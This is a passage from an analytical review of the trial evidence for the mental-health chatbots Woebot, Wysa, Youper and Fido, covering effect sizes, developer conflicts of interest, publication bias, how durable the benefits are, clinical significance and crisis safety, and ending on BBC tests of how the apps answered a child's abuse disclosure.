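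If a chatbot group improves by 2 points more than a control group and depression scores have a standard deviation of 5, dividing the difference by 5 gives an effect of 0.4. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the changes in score, about 2.7, gives 0.73. Gong and colleagues' description suggests they used the standard deviation of the changes. If they did, and the correlation was 0.85 in every trial, their depression effect of 0.55 would be about 0.30 on the more familiar scale. Their anxiety effect would fall less, to about 0.21, because they assumed a lower correlation for anxiety. Both would then be close to the figures from the 18-trial review.

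Yuan and colleagues compared final scores instead, which causes a different problem in small trials, where groups can start with different scores by chance. In the Fido trial, the chatbot group finished 1.5 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the workbook readers, so the trial counts in Fido's favour. But the chatbot group had started 1.9 points lower, and the readers improved slightly more. Such random differences should cancel out over many trials, but may not over only ten.

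The pooled figures for students depend heavily on the Kai trial. Final depression scores in its chatbot and waiting-list groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, almost exactly the pooled result. The trial also helps to explain why Shao and colleagues found a clear benefit for anxiety, while Yuan and colleagues, who did not include it, found none.

Effects can also vary a good deal around the average. Gong and colleagues give 95% prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall. For depression, the interval runs from a very large benefit of 1.23 to a slight harm of 0.13, and for anxiety, from a benefit of 0.67 to a harm of 0.15. So someone choosing a particular chatbot can't assume it has the average effect.

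Benefits were smaller at later follow-ups. Gong and colleagues found an effect of 0.32 on depression, while the effect on anxiety (0.19) was no longer significant. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low to low, mainly because many trials were at high risk of bias and results varied widely between trials. Shao and colleagues rate the certainty as low for comparisons with weak controls and very low for comparisons with another chatbot.

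### How much of this evidence concerns the four older chatbots

Very little of the pooled evidence comes from trials of these four products. Yuan and colleagues analysed ten trials, including two of Woebot (the 2017 student trial and the Stanford trial with new mothers) and one of Fido, but none of Wysa or Youper. They describe the new mothers as clinically diagnosed, although the women's average depression scores were below the threshold for even mild symptoms. Gong and colleagues excluded that trial for this reason. Shao and colleagues discuss the 2017 Woebot trial but left it out of their calculations because its published figures didn't fit their method, so their average contains no data from any of the four products.

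Yuan and colleagues searched again in August 2026 and found no further trials that met their criteria. Their average leaves out Wysa's best result, from the pilot study of Canadians with arthritis or diabetes, because they exclude pilot studies. It also leaves out Youper, which has no published randomised trial.

Some reviewers also fail to distinguish clearly between scripted and generative chatbots. Cavalera and colleagues list Woebot and Wysa among the "first GenAI therapy systems" and then discuss Therabot as a more recent example. A reader could easily mistake Therabot's results for confirmation of Woebot's. Woebot Health's own two-week comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of what a language model adds to one of the four chatbots, but it did not measure depression or anxiety.

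## Who designed, paid for and wrote the studies

People who had built, advised on or held shares in the chatbot helped to write the main study of each of the four products. This is common with new treatments and doesn't make the results wrong. But it means people who wanted the chatbot to succeed often chose what to compare it with, decided which results to emphasise and wrote the conclusions.

The table covers the main study of each product and the NHS trial of Wysa.

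| Study | Authors tied to the developer | Who paid | Who held the data | Registration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, 2017 | One of three (the founder) | Woebot Labs covered participants' payments | Stanford (questionnaires), the company (usage) | None | Less depression than with an ebook |
| Wysa, 2018 | All three | Wysa paid the publication fees | Wysa | None | Heavy users improved more than light users |
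| Wysa, NHS trial | At least one of nine | Public research funds | University of Plymouth | Submitted before enrolment | No difference, but too few patients |
| Youper, 2021 | Four of six | No funder named | Youper | None reported | Symptoms fell, with no control group |
| Fido, 2024 | All four | Polish science ministry | The researchers, who published it | During enrolment | No difference from a workbook |

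### The researchers and the companies

Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, was joint first author of the 2017 trial and its corresponding author, so questions about it went to the company. But *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* describes some separation between the company and the results. Stanford's ethics board approved the trial, and Stanford paid the participants and collected their questionnaires. The company collected only the usage records. The paper doesn't identify who analysed the results, which matters more because the analyst had to decide how to handle the missing scores.

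Becky Inkster of the University of Cambridge and Vinod Subramanian designed the first Wysa study, analysed the data and wrote the paper, using records that Wysa supplied. Inkster was a scientific adviser to Wysa, though she declared no fiduciary ties to it. Subramanian was a paid consultant to the company, and their co-author Shubhankar Sarda was an employee.

Inkster and colleagues added no questions to the app. Most of the feedback they analysed came from users answering the chatbot's question "Have I been able to help you feel better yet?", usually with a ready-made reply. They report in the abstract that 67.7% of the feedback was favourable, but 86 of the 95 people who gave any were heavy users, so it mostly reflects the views of people who had kept using the app.

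The NHS trial was much more independent of Wysa. Its funders were the National Institute for Health Research and NHSX, which was then the NHS's digital technology unit. As sponsor, the University of Plymouth was responsible for the trial, and it stored the data on its own servers. But Inkster was one of the nine authors, and the ISRCTN registry entry lists a Wysa employee, Emma Selby, as the public contact.

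Edward Meinert and Madison Milne-Ives had also written a review with Inkster and an E. Selby, presumably the same Selby. The review, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in mobile apps for mental health*, describes the evidence for such apps' effectiveness as limited. The NHS trial later reported no evidence that Wysa treats depression. Neither conclusion favours the apps, but because of these ties the trial is better described as "publicly funded" than "independent".

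*Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases*, a Canadian trial, is arguably the most independent of the Wysa studies. Its three authors all worked at the University of New Brunswick. They registered the trial and coded the data to hide which group was which during the analysis. However, they used a version of Wysa with extra material on chronic illness, which presumably required the company's help.

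Four Youper employees, including the founder, Jose Hamilton Vargas, co-wrote the 2021 study. The two Stanford authors, Ashish Mehta and James Gross, declared no conflicts of interest. But the data came from Youper's customers, and the company had collected it during normal business before anyone used it for research.

Karkosz and colleagues had all helped to develop Fido, so when they designed the trial they had years of work and some professional pride at stake, but probably not much money. They recruited participants in May and June 2022, and the spin-off company was founded in April 2023. By the time the paper appeared in 2024, three of them had stock options in the company. Emplocity, a commercial firm, built Fido and supplied its language technology.

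A government-funded study may still be run by the company whose product it tests. In 2024, Darcy disclosed in *National Academies AI and Neuroscience Workshop* that Woebot Health had received federal money through a programme for small businesses, including a 2019–2024 grant to help test its product in a randomised trial of people with substance use disorders.

### How an interest can affect a study without misconduct

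Researchers who have spent years building a chatbot usually believe that it works, and this belief can affect their results even if they falsify nothing. A study involves dozens of decisions with more than one reasonable answer, and people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

The choice of comparison group is probably the most important of these decisions. There were innocent reasons to choose the ebook used in the Woebot trial, since it was free, came from a government agency and took no effort to send. But it taught no CBT, which made it easier to beat than the workbook in the Fido trial.

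Researchers can also choose among outcomes and analyses. If a chatbot has no effect, a trial with one outcome still has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference in either direction. The 2017 Woebot trial measured four outcomes. If they were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With eight outcomes, as in the Fido trial, it would be about 34%. The real figures are lower because depression, anxiety and mood tend to change together, but they are still well above 5%.

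In the 2018 Wysa study, Inkster and colleagues tried three screening cutoffs, and heavy users had a significant advantage only at the strictest. A second kind of test at that cutoff, run after removing outliers, gave a similar result (P = 0.028). Earlier research supported the strict cutoff, and to their credit, they also reported the weaker results. But the abstract contains only the significant one. Because no analysis plan was registered in advance, readers can't tell whether the researchers would have featured a different cutoff if it had given a stronger result.

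Like the Woebot team, the Wysa researchers did not register their study because they considered the participants nonclinical. This is odd, since they had selected people with severe symptoms.

Optimism can also affect the wording. In the limitations section of the Youper paper, Mehta and colleagues write that the lack of a control group made it "impossible to determine" whether symptoms fell simply because time had passed. In the abstract, which a busy reader is much more likely to see, they contradict this by writing that their findings "demonstrate the acceptability and effectiveness of Youper as a treatment".

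Company presentations can be more selective than papers. Darcy summarised the 2017 trial on a slide as a 22% reduction in depression, with "N=70". The Woebot group's average did fall by 22%, but only 34 of the 70 participants were given Woebot. The same slide gives a 40% reduction for new mothers. That figure comes from 28 women with at least mild symptoms, in a trial of 192. The trial's two groups finished 0.14 points apart on average. The slide gives no figure for the women who had usual care, so the audience could not tell how much of the 40% was due to Woebot. It does state that the FDA had not evaluated these versions of Woebot.

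Finally, a company can leave a study unpublished, as seems to have happened with the first WB001 trial. This can happen for ordinary reasons, such as staff leaving, the product changing, or a paper about a discontinued version bringing in no customers. Everyone involved also has less reason to find time to write up a disappointing result.

### What missing trials do to the average

Suppose a chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores by 1 point more than the control, and several teams test it in trials about as precise as the 2017 Woebot trial, which had a standard error of roughly 1 point. Their estimates will vary around the true value by chance, and only about one in six will exceed the roughly 2 points needed for statistical significance.

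If only those trials reach a journal, their estimates will average about 2.5 points. Readers would then think the chatbot was two and a half times as good as it is, even if every paper was honestly reported and every calculation correct. A meta-analysis would not help much, because it would combine the same inflated results.

The example shows why a small first trial with a statistically significant result tends to overestimate a modest effect, and why publishing later trials matters. Its match with Woebot's 2.5 points is a coincidence, and there is no sign that the company hid earlier failures.

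In *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder?* (2015), Driessen, Hollon and colleagues traced 55 psychotherapy trials that had started with funding from the US National Institutes of Health and found that 13 had never led to a publication. In the published trials, therapy outperformed control conditions by 0.52 standard deviations. When the team obtained missing data from the investigators and added the unpublished trials, the difference fell by a quarter, to 0.39. These trials were publicly funded and most of the researchers had no product to sell, so the problem can arise without commercial interests.

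### What research on allegiance has found

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a related problem called allegiance. A researcher has an allegiance to a therapy if they developed it, trained in it or openly favour it. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (2013), Munder, Brütsch and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses and found a moderate average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and their results. Allegiance accounted for about 7% of the variation in results.

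The correlation does not prove bias, since researchers may favour a therapy because it works. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012). They examined 29 comparisons between trauma-focused therapies that they considered about equally effective. If allegiance only reflected real differences between treatments, it should not have predicted the results, but it explained 12% of the variation. This is fairly good evidence that at least part of the association is bias, although it depends on the therapies being about equally effective.

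However, *Researcher allegiance and meta-analysis* (1995), by Gaffan, Tsaousis and Kemp-Wheeler, found that allegiance predicted the results of older trials of cognitive therapy for depression, but not those of trials published between 1987 and 1994. The 2013 review also found that the size of the association depended on whether a meta-analysis's authors believed in allegiance bias, so research on allegiance may itself be biased by researchers' beliefs.

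Research on financial interests mostly concerns drugs and medical devices. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, so those checks did not explain the gap. A reader who looks only for proper randomisation and low dropout could miss why a company's trial came out well.

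We can't use any of these figures to work out how much to subtract from a chatbot's result, because they come from face-to-face therapy and from drugs, and are averages over very different studies. A chatbot's developer may also have both an allegiance and shares, and we can't simply add the two effects.

The trials of the four chatbots don't consistently show larger benefits when company staff took part. Researchers outside the companies found that Wysa reduced depression by about 3 points more than no treatment, and Woebot by about 2 points more than a waiting list. Trials with Woebot Health staff among the authors found no clear advantage for Woebot on depression over usual care or a waiting list in new mothers, or over a waiting list in people with substance problems. These results are the opposite of what would be expected if developer bias were the main influence.

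This is only weak evidence that developer ties are harmless, because there are few trials and they recruited very different people, many of whom had little depression to treat. The other outside trial, which compared Woebot with ELIZA, found no difference. These results suggest that conflict-of-interest statements alone are a poor basis for ranking the studies. The choice of participants and comparison group probably matters more.

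### The case for trials run by developers

Developers are often the only people willing and able to run a first trial. The 2017 Woebot paper makes a reasonable argument for testing a commercial product. It cites a review of 5,464 abstracts that found only five mental health apps supported by randomised trials, none of which the public could buy or download as of January 2014. Companies were selling untested apps, and universities couldn't maintain the ones they had tested. A joint trial by a company and a university was one way to address both problems.

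Companies also have data that outsiders can't easily collect. A university couldn't easily have recruited 4,517 paying customers for a study of Youper, for example, and Mehta and colleagues are right that volunteers in trials may behave differently from people who find an app themselves. But Youper's employees were in a better position than anyone else to create a control group, which they could have done by randomly delaying access to some features or offering some subscribers a simpler version.

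The argument is much stronger for a first trial than for later ones, because once an app is on sale, other researchers can test it without the company's permission. Researchers with no stake in Woebot did this in the tinnitus trial.

Another defence is that the authors did disclose their interests, in some cases in useful detail. Readers would know much less without those statements. In the Fido and Wysa disclosures, the authors distinguish between developing a product, advising a company and holding stock options.

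The Fido trial is the best counterexample to a cynical reading of these studies. Its authors predicted that the chatbot would do better than the book, but reported in the abstract that it didn't, even though they had already started a company to sell it. They also published their data, which suggests they weren't hiding anything. Some of their claims for Fido are too strong, but they reported the main comparison clearly enough for readers to see this.

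### What disclosure leaves unfixed

A disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful but doesn't identify a study's weaknesses. A reader who learns that Darcy founded Woebot still has to work out that the ebook was a weak comparison. Disclosure also doesn't help with unpublished trials, because there is no paper to include it in.

Registering a trial in advance makes it harder for researchers to change its main outcome after seeing the results. The researchers in the NHS trial submitted their ISRCTN entry nine days before enrolling the first patient, although the registration was not complete until a month later. It lists one primary outcome, PHQ-9 scores at three months, and ten secondary ones. If Wysa had improved only one secondary outcome, the researchers could not have presented that as the purpose of the trial without anyone noticing.

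Registration also makes smaller changes of plan visible, even when it comes after enrolment has begun, as it did in the Fido study. Karkosz and colleagues had planned to use each participant's chatbot records, but for technical and ethical reasons could not link them to the questionnaires. They reported this change and instead used participants' own estimates of how often they had used Fido.

A registry can also make results public sooner, if someone posts them. The NHS researchers posted basic results in November 2023, four months after the trial ended and more than two years before the journal paper. The WB001 entry shows that a trial took place, but its results are missing, so readers can't learn from it what happened to the women in the trial.

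Shared data would help readers deal with mistakes and questionable analyses. Readers can use the Fido data to correct the mistake in the published table, but they have no shared data to resolve the oddities in the 2017 Woebot paper. The NHS team offers anonymised data on request, subject to an agreement about its use, which is a reasonable compromise.

Wysa's own NHS study is much more closed. According to its ISRCTN entry, the company's research team analyses the data and will not share it, because it has no data-sharing agreements with anyone else. The NHS services receive only the results. A file with each person's questionnaire scores, dates and amount of app use would be enough to check the main result, and the company could remove anything that might identify a patient. It wouldn't need to share the conversations, which raise serious privacy concerns.

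Even with registration and open data, a developer can still choose an easy comparison, such as a leaflet. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the result should choose the control group and preferably also analyse the data. The developer can still supply the app and fix technical faults. The NHS trial came fairly close to this model. It failed because it recruited too few patients, which was unrelated to who ran it.

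Outside researchers could still run such a trial of Wysa or Youper, but not of Woebot. If Stanford has kept the 2017 questionnaires, releasing them would be the most useful remaining step towards settling what that trial found.

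## Whether the symptom reductions hold outside short trials

Woebot's and Wysa's favourable results come from study volunteers who used the chatbots for two to eight weeks. An ordinary user may be older or more ill, has no researcher collecting questionnaires, and presumably wants the improvement to last longer than a month. Few trials have tested chatbots under those conditions, so some of the evidence has to come from online CBT courses. These teach similar exercises, usually in weekly lessons, and researchers have studied them for longer and in far more people.

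### How long a benefit lasts

The published depression results for the four chatbots stop at about 12 weeks, and most stop much sooner. *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 8,107 people from 36 trials of online CBT. The courses lasted nine weeks on average. At the end, people who had taken an unguided course scored 0.9 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people in usual care, and 2.5 points lower than people on a waiting list.

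The advantage then shrank. People who took a guided course, with support from a therapist or trained helper, finished treatment 1.7 points ahead of usual care. They were 1.1 points ahead six months after joining the trial and 0.5 points ahead after 12 months, though the interval around the 12-month figure just includes zero. Karyotaki and colleagues found no significant difference between guided and unguided courses at either later point, so unguided courses probably ended up with a similar advantage. They conclude that both kinds work in the long term, but a half-point advantage is weak support for that claim.

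Mamukashvili-Delau, Koburger and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Efficacy of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Self-Help Programs for Adults*, examined courses with no more than ten minutes of support a week. Users were 0.59 standard deviations ahead of the comparison groups six to eight months after treatment, but beyond eight months the difference was only 0.12 and not significant. This looks like the same decline, but there may have been no benefit to lose. The later figure comes from a single British trial, and that trial had found no short-term effect either, according to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Major Depressive Disorder*.

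Zhou and colleagues tested a seven-lesson course, delivered through the Chinese messaging app WeChat, in adults with major depression. After eight weeks, people given the course did 3.65 points better on the PHQ-9 than a waiting-list group who had only usual care. At the 12-month follow-up, course users still scored 3.9 points lower than when they started, and the researchers describe the benefit as sustained. However, they had offered the course to the waiting-list group after week 8, so there was no comparison group at 12 months.

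Results for adolescents are similar. *A comparison of the effectiveness of cognitive behavioural interventions*, a review of trials in this age group, reports that effects were generally weaker after six to 12 months, when no form of CBT was clearly better than no treatment. Unguided self-help still outperformed usual care by 0.39 standard deviations, though the true difference could be close to zero.

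A chatbot's benefit would probably be smaller after a year than after a month, though it might not disappear. Kai users were still doing better than people on the waiting list three months after treatment. People can also return to an app whenever their mood drops, which could help the benefit last, but nobody has followed users of the four chatbots for long enough to find out.

### Who the volunteers were

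A typical participant was a well-educated woman in her twenties with mild or moderate symptoms. In the Fido trial, for example, all 81 participants had finished general secondary school, and 45 had a degree.

Karyotaki and colleagues found that unguided online courses outperformed usual care however depressed people were at the start, but people with worse symptoms gained more from having a guide. Among those with moderately severe depression, 55% of people with a guide halved their symptoms, compared with 40% of people without one. Among those with moderate depression, 46% did so with a guide and 39% without. A chatbot might therefore help people who are more ill than most trial volunteers, but they would also benefit most from a human guide.

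Age probably matters less. In the Youper study, Mehta and colleagues found no significant link between users' age or gender and how quickly their symptoms fell, though the study had no control group. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It combined 168 trials, whose participants were 39 on average, and found no significant difference in effects in trials with older participants. This is reassuring about people in middle age, but it is little evidence about someone of 75.

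Many people with depression have other conditions, and the Youper data suggest that their improvement may hold slightly less well. Between weeks 2 and 4, depression scores rose by about 0.3 points for each additional diagnosis a user reported, a difference of nearly a point between someone with four diagnoses and someone with one. This was an exploratory analysis, and Karyotaki and colleagues could not check the finding in their much larger dataset because too few trials had recorded other illnesses. The Canadian trial of Wysa recruited people with arthritis or diabetes, but it excluded anyone already seeing a mental health professional.

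Results may also not hold in other languages and countries, so a good result for an English version is weak evidence that a translation will work. Harrer and colleagues found no eligible trials from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. Besides translating the WeChat course, Zhou and colleagues replaced metaphors and example characters, suggested activities that fit local customs and budgets, and presented the course as "mood management" because depression is stigmatised. A chatbot that accepts typed answers also has to recognise how people describe their troubles in each language, which Fido often failed to do in Polish.

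### Prompts, payments and people who stop

Study participants have more reasons than ordinary users to keep using an app. Mehta and colleagues point out that paid volunteers may feel obliged to continue, and that even one contact with a study coordinator could increase use. Karkosz and colleagues acknowledge that payments, regular surveys and psychological assessments could have affected their results. Ordinary Fido users would not be paid and might not have the surveys or assessments.

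Comparisons between trials give some evidence that encouragement increases the effect. Harrer and colleagues separately analysed eight trials of depression programmes with no reported encouragement, either from a person or from automatic reminders. The average effect was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 for unguided programmes as a whole. The trials differed in other ways too, so encouragement may not explain the whole gap. All eight trials also required a diagnostic interview, so even these participants had spoken to somebody about their depression.

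Some encouragement survives outside a trial. Woebot's regular messages, for example, were part of the product, and every user got them.

Use of mental health apps falls quickly outside studies. *We Have Spent Time, Money, and Effort* (2024) cites an earlier finding that the median retention rate for self-help mental health apps on Android phones was between 3% and 4% at both 15 and 30 days. In studies of mental health self-help programmes, retention ranged from 40% to 100%, but researchers measure it differently, and some count people who finished only half of a programme.

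Among Youper's paying subscribers, 91% used the app in the first week, 60% in the second, 52% in the third and 43% in the fourth, but people who have paid are a poor guide to how people use a free app. Even among the NHS volunteers given Wysa for free, 12 of the 30 in the analysis never used it.

Even in studies, retention varies widely. *Smartphone apps for mental health*, a systematic review from 2025, describes one study that retained 26% of participants by the end of treatment, and another that retained 90% after a week and 50% after eight weeks. *Long-Term Efficacy of a Mobile Mental Wellness Program* reports retention between 85% and 98%, and attributes this to screening that included an exercise designed to select motivated people and motivate them further. Such screening is sensible if the aim is a complete dataset, but it means the results apply mainly to very motivated people.

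Someone who stops early may have learned to question a thought in three conversations and no longer need the app. But the least active user in the 2017 Woebot trial checked in eight times in about two weeks. Most people who download an app probably never use it that much, and the trial provides no evidence on the effect of only two visits.

### With and without a human guide

Online CBT without a guide has a modest effect. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports an average effect on depression of 0.31 standard deviations across 34 trials. The figure falls to 0.22 after excluding trials at high risk of bias and correcting for small studies that may have gone unpublished.

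A guide helps, at least at first. Karyotaki and colleagues found that people with a guide scored 0.8 points better on the PHQ-9 at the end of treatment than people without one, and completed 76% of their course compared with 54%. Most of the guides were not licensed therapists. Many were psychology students and some were lay people, and there was no strong evidence that professionals got better results.

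Harrer and colleagues found almost no difference between guided and unguided programmes when they compared across trials. But in two trials that randomly assigned people to a guided or an unguided version of the same programme, the guided version did better by 0.27 and 0.48 standard deviations. These two trials are fairer comparisons because both versions had the same content and similar users.

Other trials, however, found no clear reduction in symptoms from adding a human guide. In *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, students with a human guide completed more sessions than those with automated guidance, but their symptoms did not differ significantly. In *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders*, people with and without a guide were doing about equally well 24 weeks after starting, although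 only 155 of the 401 participants completed the main depression questionnaire at that point.

A chatbot can do some of a human guide's work, such as reminding people to practise, asking how an exercise went and replying sympathetically, so it might do better than an ordinary unguided course. There is little evidence that it fully replaces a guide, and in the Vira trial people who also had a human coach did clearly better.

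The course results may also overstate the benefit to expect from chatbots on phones. Karyotaki and colleagues excluded programmes available only on smartphones. Harrer and colleagues included them and found effects 0.23 standard deviations smaller than for programmes on the web or a computer, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Whether patients would notice the difference

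To judge whether an average difference matters, researchers need to know how much change patients notice. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from two trials with 1,122 patients, who filled in questionnaires several times and reported whether they felt better than last time. The researchers calculated that a score had to fall by an average of 3.7 points on the PHQ-9, or 3.3 on the GAD-7, for a patient to have a 50% chance of feeling better.

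The fall in PHQ-9 score that was enough depended heavily on the starting score. People starting at 10 needed a fall of 3 points, those starting at 14, roughly the average in the Woebot group in 2017, needed 5, and those starting at 20 needed 8.

Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, found a smaller figure among 400 patients in British general practice. A fall of about 2 points best separated people who felt better from those who felt the same, which is close to the standard used in the NHS trial of Wysa.

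Some other common thresholds are higher because they serve a different purpose. Under one rule in *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy*, a patient has reliably improved only if their score falls by at least 6 points, a minimum meant to exclude changes that could easily be measurement error. Under another, a patient who goes from 9 to 8 counts as a success because they have crossed a cutoff. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a study of a digital peer support platform, uses 5 points. A company that can choose its threshold after seeing the data could greatly increase its reported success rate.

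Woebot did 2.5 points better than the ebook and about 2.3 points better than a waiting list in the tinnitus trial. Wysa did 2.3 to 3.1 points better than no treatment, and Fido did no better than the workbook. The Woebot and Wysa differences meet the 2-point standard, but none reaches 3.7 points.

That comparison understates the chatbots' benefit a little, because the thresholds describe a person's total change between two dates, while these leads are only the part the chatbot added. Someone whose score would have fallen by 2 points anyway, and falls by another 2.5 with a chatbot, improves by 4.5 points and may well notice.

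Most chatbot volunteers had fairly mild symptoms, the range where research is least clear about how changes in questionnaire scores relate to feeling better. Kounali and colleagues conclude that people with few symptoms are unlikely to notice a benefit if treatment lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues found that people with very low scores were as likely as not to report feeling better even when their scores had not changed. They suspect that the questionnaires are not sensitive enough at low scores.

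The same average can also come from very different individual results. Suppose a chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores by an average of 2.5 points in a group of 100 people. Perhaps 25 people improve by 10 points each and the other 75 don't improve at all. Or perhaps 70 people improve by 5 points, 20 stay the same and 10 get worse by 10 points. A clinician would feel very differently about recommending a chatbot with the second set of results.

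Researchers can learn more by counting how many people in each group improved or worsened by a set amount. In the Chinese trial, 41% of the course group who answered at week 8 had halved their PHQ-9 scores, compared with 18% of the waiting-list group. That is 23 more people in every 100, even though the course's average benefit was slightly below the 3.7-point threshold. No one can tell who improved because of the course, since some of those who improved would have done so without it.

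Wysa may have affected patients differently in the NHS trial. The standard deviation of depression scores rose from 5.1 to 6.6 in the Wysa group and fell from 4.4 to 3.8 in the control group. Scores would spread out like this if Wysa helped some patients while others got worse using it, leaving an average benefit of zero. But with only 46 patients in poorly matched groups, the difference could also be due to chance.

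### If a service offered a chatbot to 1,000 people

A trial's average covers only people who agreed to take part, but a health service also has to consider those who decline. In the NHS trial, 99 of the 625 patients invited (15.8%) consented. If a service offered a chatbot to 1,000 people and the same share accepted, 158 would use it. If those 158 improved by an extra 2.5 points each on the PHQ-9, as the Woebot group did in 2017, and the other 842 got no benefit, the extra improvement would average about 0.4 points per person offered the chatbot.

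However, the NHS patients had to consent to a study, fill in questionnaires and accept a one-in-three chance of waiting 12 weeks for Wysa. Many people who would refuse all that might tap a link from their doctor, but people who accept an app that easily may be less likely to open it. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Share who accept | Average extra improvement among those who accept | Average per person offered |
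|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 2.5 points | 0.40 points |
| 15.8% | 1.5 points (40% never open the app) | 0.24 points |
| 15.8% | 0.9 points (as for unguided courses against usual care) | 0.14 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 0.45 points |
| 80% | 2.5 points | 2.00 points |

The 1.5-point row assumes that only people who use the chatbot get the 2.5-point benefit, which is reasonable because every Woebot user in 2017 used it repeatedly. Persuading more people to accept the chatbot can matter as much as improving it. A 0.9-point benefit does slightly more for the whole group if half of people accept than a 2.5-point benefit does if 15.8% accept.

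A service can use the average benefit per person offered the app to estimate how much its patients' scores will change overall. Someone deciding whether to try the app needs the benefit among people who accept it instead.

### When a small effect is worth having

A small average effect can be good value if the treatment is cheap. If a service pays $45 a year for each user, about what Youper charged in 2020, and one user in ten halves their symptoms as a result, the service spends $450 for each such improvement. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes a trial in which online CBT was cost-effective compared with usual care, and more clearly so without a therapist's support than with it.

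The argument is stronger where people would otherwise get nothing. Even in rich countries, fewer than half of people with mental disorders receive minimally adequate treatment, according to Harrer and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues report that services reach only 9.5% of people with major depression in China, which has about 2.2 psychiatrists per 100,000 people. Nobody is going to train enough therapists to close that gap soon. Karyotaki and colleagues suggest offering unguided courses widely to people with mild symptoms and giving more depressed people priority for human guides. This seems a sensible way to use scarce staff, and a chatbot could be used in the same way as an unguided course if it works at least as well.

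But people who use these apps often already have care. Nearly half of Youper's subscribers were already taking medication or seeing a therapist. Where other help is available, a digital programme may add little. In the student trial that compared human and automated guidance, a third group given usual care improved about as much as the other two. About a quarter of the usual-care group saw a mental health professional during the trial.

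Low cost also favours other kinds of self-help. The workbook in the Fido trial did as well as the chatbot, and a library can lend the same copy to many people. To justify choosing a chatbot, supporters need to show that it reaches people who wouldn't open a workbook, or that its users are more likely to keep going.

The most useful trial would offer a chatbot to a random selection of participants and then measure everyone, including people who ignore the offer. It should last at least six months and record whether participants seek other treatment sooner, later or not at all. Volunteers in the Fido trial said the chatbot had encouraged them to start therapy, while Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek it. If a chatbot leads even a few seriously depressed people to put off treatment, the harm to them could outweigh small gains among many others.

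Such a trial would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average benefit of 0.4 points per person offered a chatbot, assuming a standard deviation of 5. NHS Talking Therapies already uses the PHQ-9 as a standard measure, so it could collect much of the data fairly cheaply. But its patients have found a service, so researchers would have to recruit people with no care separately, perhaps through general practices or employers.

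## Safety and legal limits when no clinician is watching

A chatbot can lower a group's average depression score while a few of its users come to serious harm. In ordinary care, part of a clinician's job is to notice those few. Woebot, Wysa, Youper and Fido had no clinician in the conversation, so they relied mainly on software that scanned for signs of a crisis and referred users to outside help.

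### What a supervising clinician would do

Suppose a student tells her therapist that she has stopped going to lectures and that her family would be better off without her. The therapist would ask whether she has thought about ending her life, has a plan and the means to carry it out, and has acted on it recently. *AI Mental Health Apps* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a test of five apps, describes two standard tools. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale helps a clinician judge how serious the danger is. The Stanley-Brown safety plan records the student's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep lethal means out of reach.

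If the danger were immediate, the therapist could call an ambulance or a relative. Otherwise, the therapist would ask again the following week. The therapist could also notice slower deterioration, such as a PHQ-9 score that rose three weeks running, and replace the thought exercises with something else or refer the student to a doctor.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often seek reassurance, which relieves them briefly but keeps the disorder going, so the right treatment may withhold it. Common Sense Media argues that a chatbot that is always ready to reassure could make OCD worse. This is plausible given how treatment works, but its assessment didn't measure whether real users got worse.

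When users disclosed a risk, the chatbots did much less than a therapist would, and nobody was there to check whether users called the helplines they were given. In the trial reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Woebot users who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or long-standing depression automatically received numbers for a helpline and a crisis text line. A later version prompted users to seek help when they disclosed a risk, according to Jackson and colleagues. Fido recognised suicidal thoughts and showed helpline numbers.

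Clinicians are not very good at predicting suicide either. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* that traditional methods based on risk factors do only slightly better than chance. With some established risk scales, as few as 5.5% of the people flagged went on to have the predicted outcome. A clinician's main advantage is probably being able to ask another question, return to the subject later and send help.

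### The BBC's tests in 2018

In December 2018 the BBC reported on how Woebot and Wysa handled messages from a child in danger. According to *2.3.1 Safety*, an online account of safety problems in digital mental health, BBC reporter Geoff White found that neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help.

A BBC tester wrote to Woebot as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot said it was sorry, but that this showed "how much you care about connection" and was "really kind of beautiful". When the tester added that they were scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it "more balanced". The BBC then sent a message about being pressured into sex at 12, and Woebot's reply mentioned a "magic dial" for adjusting anxiety.

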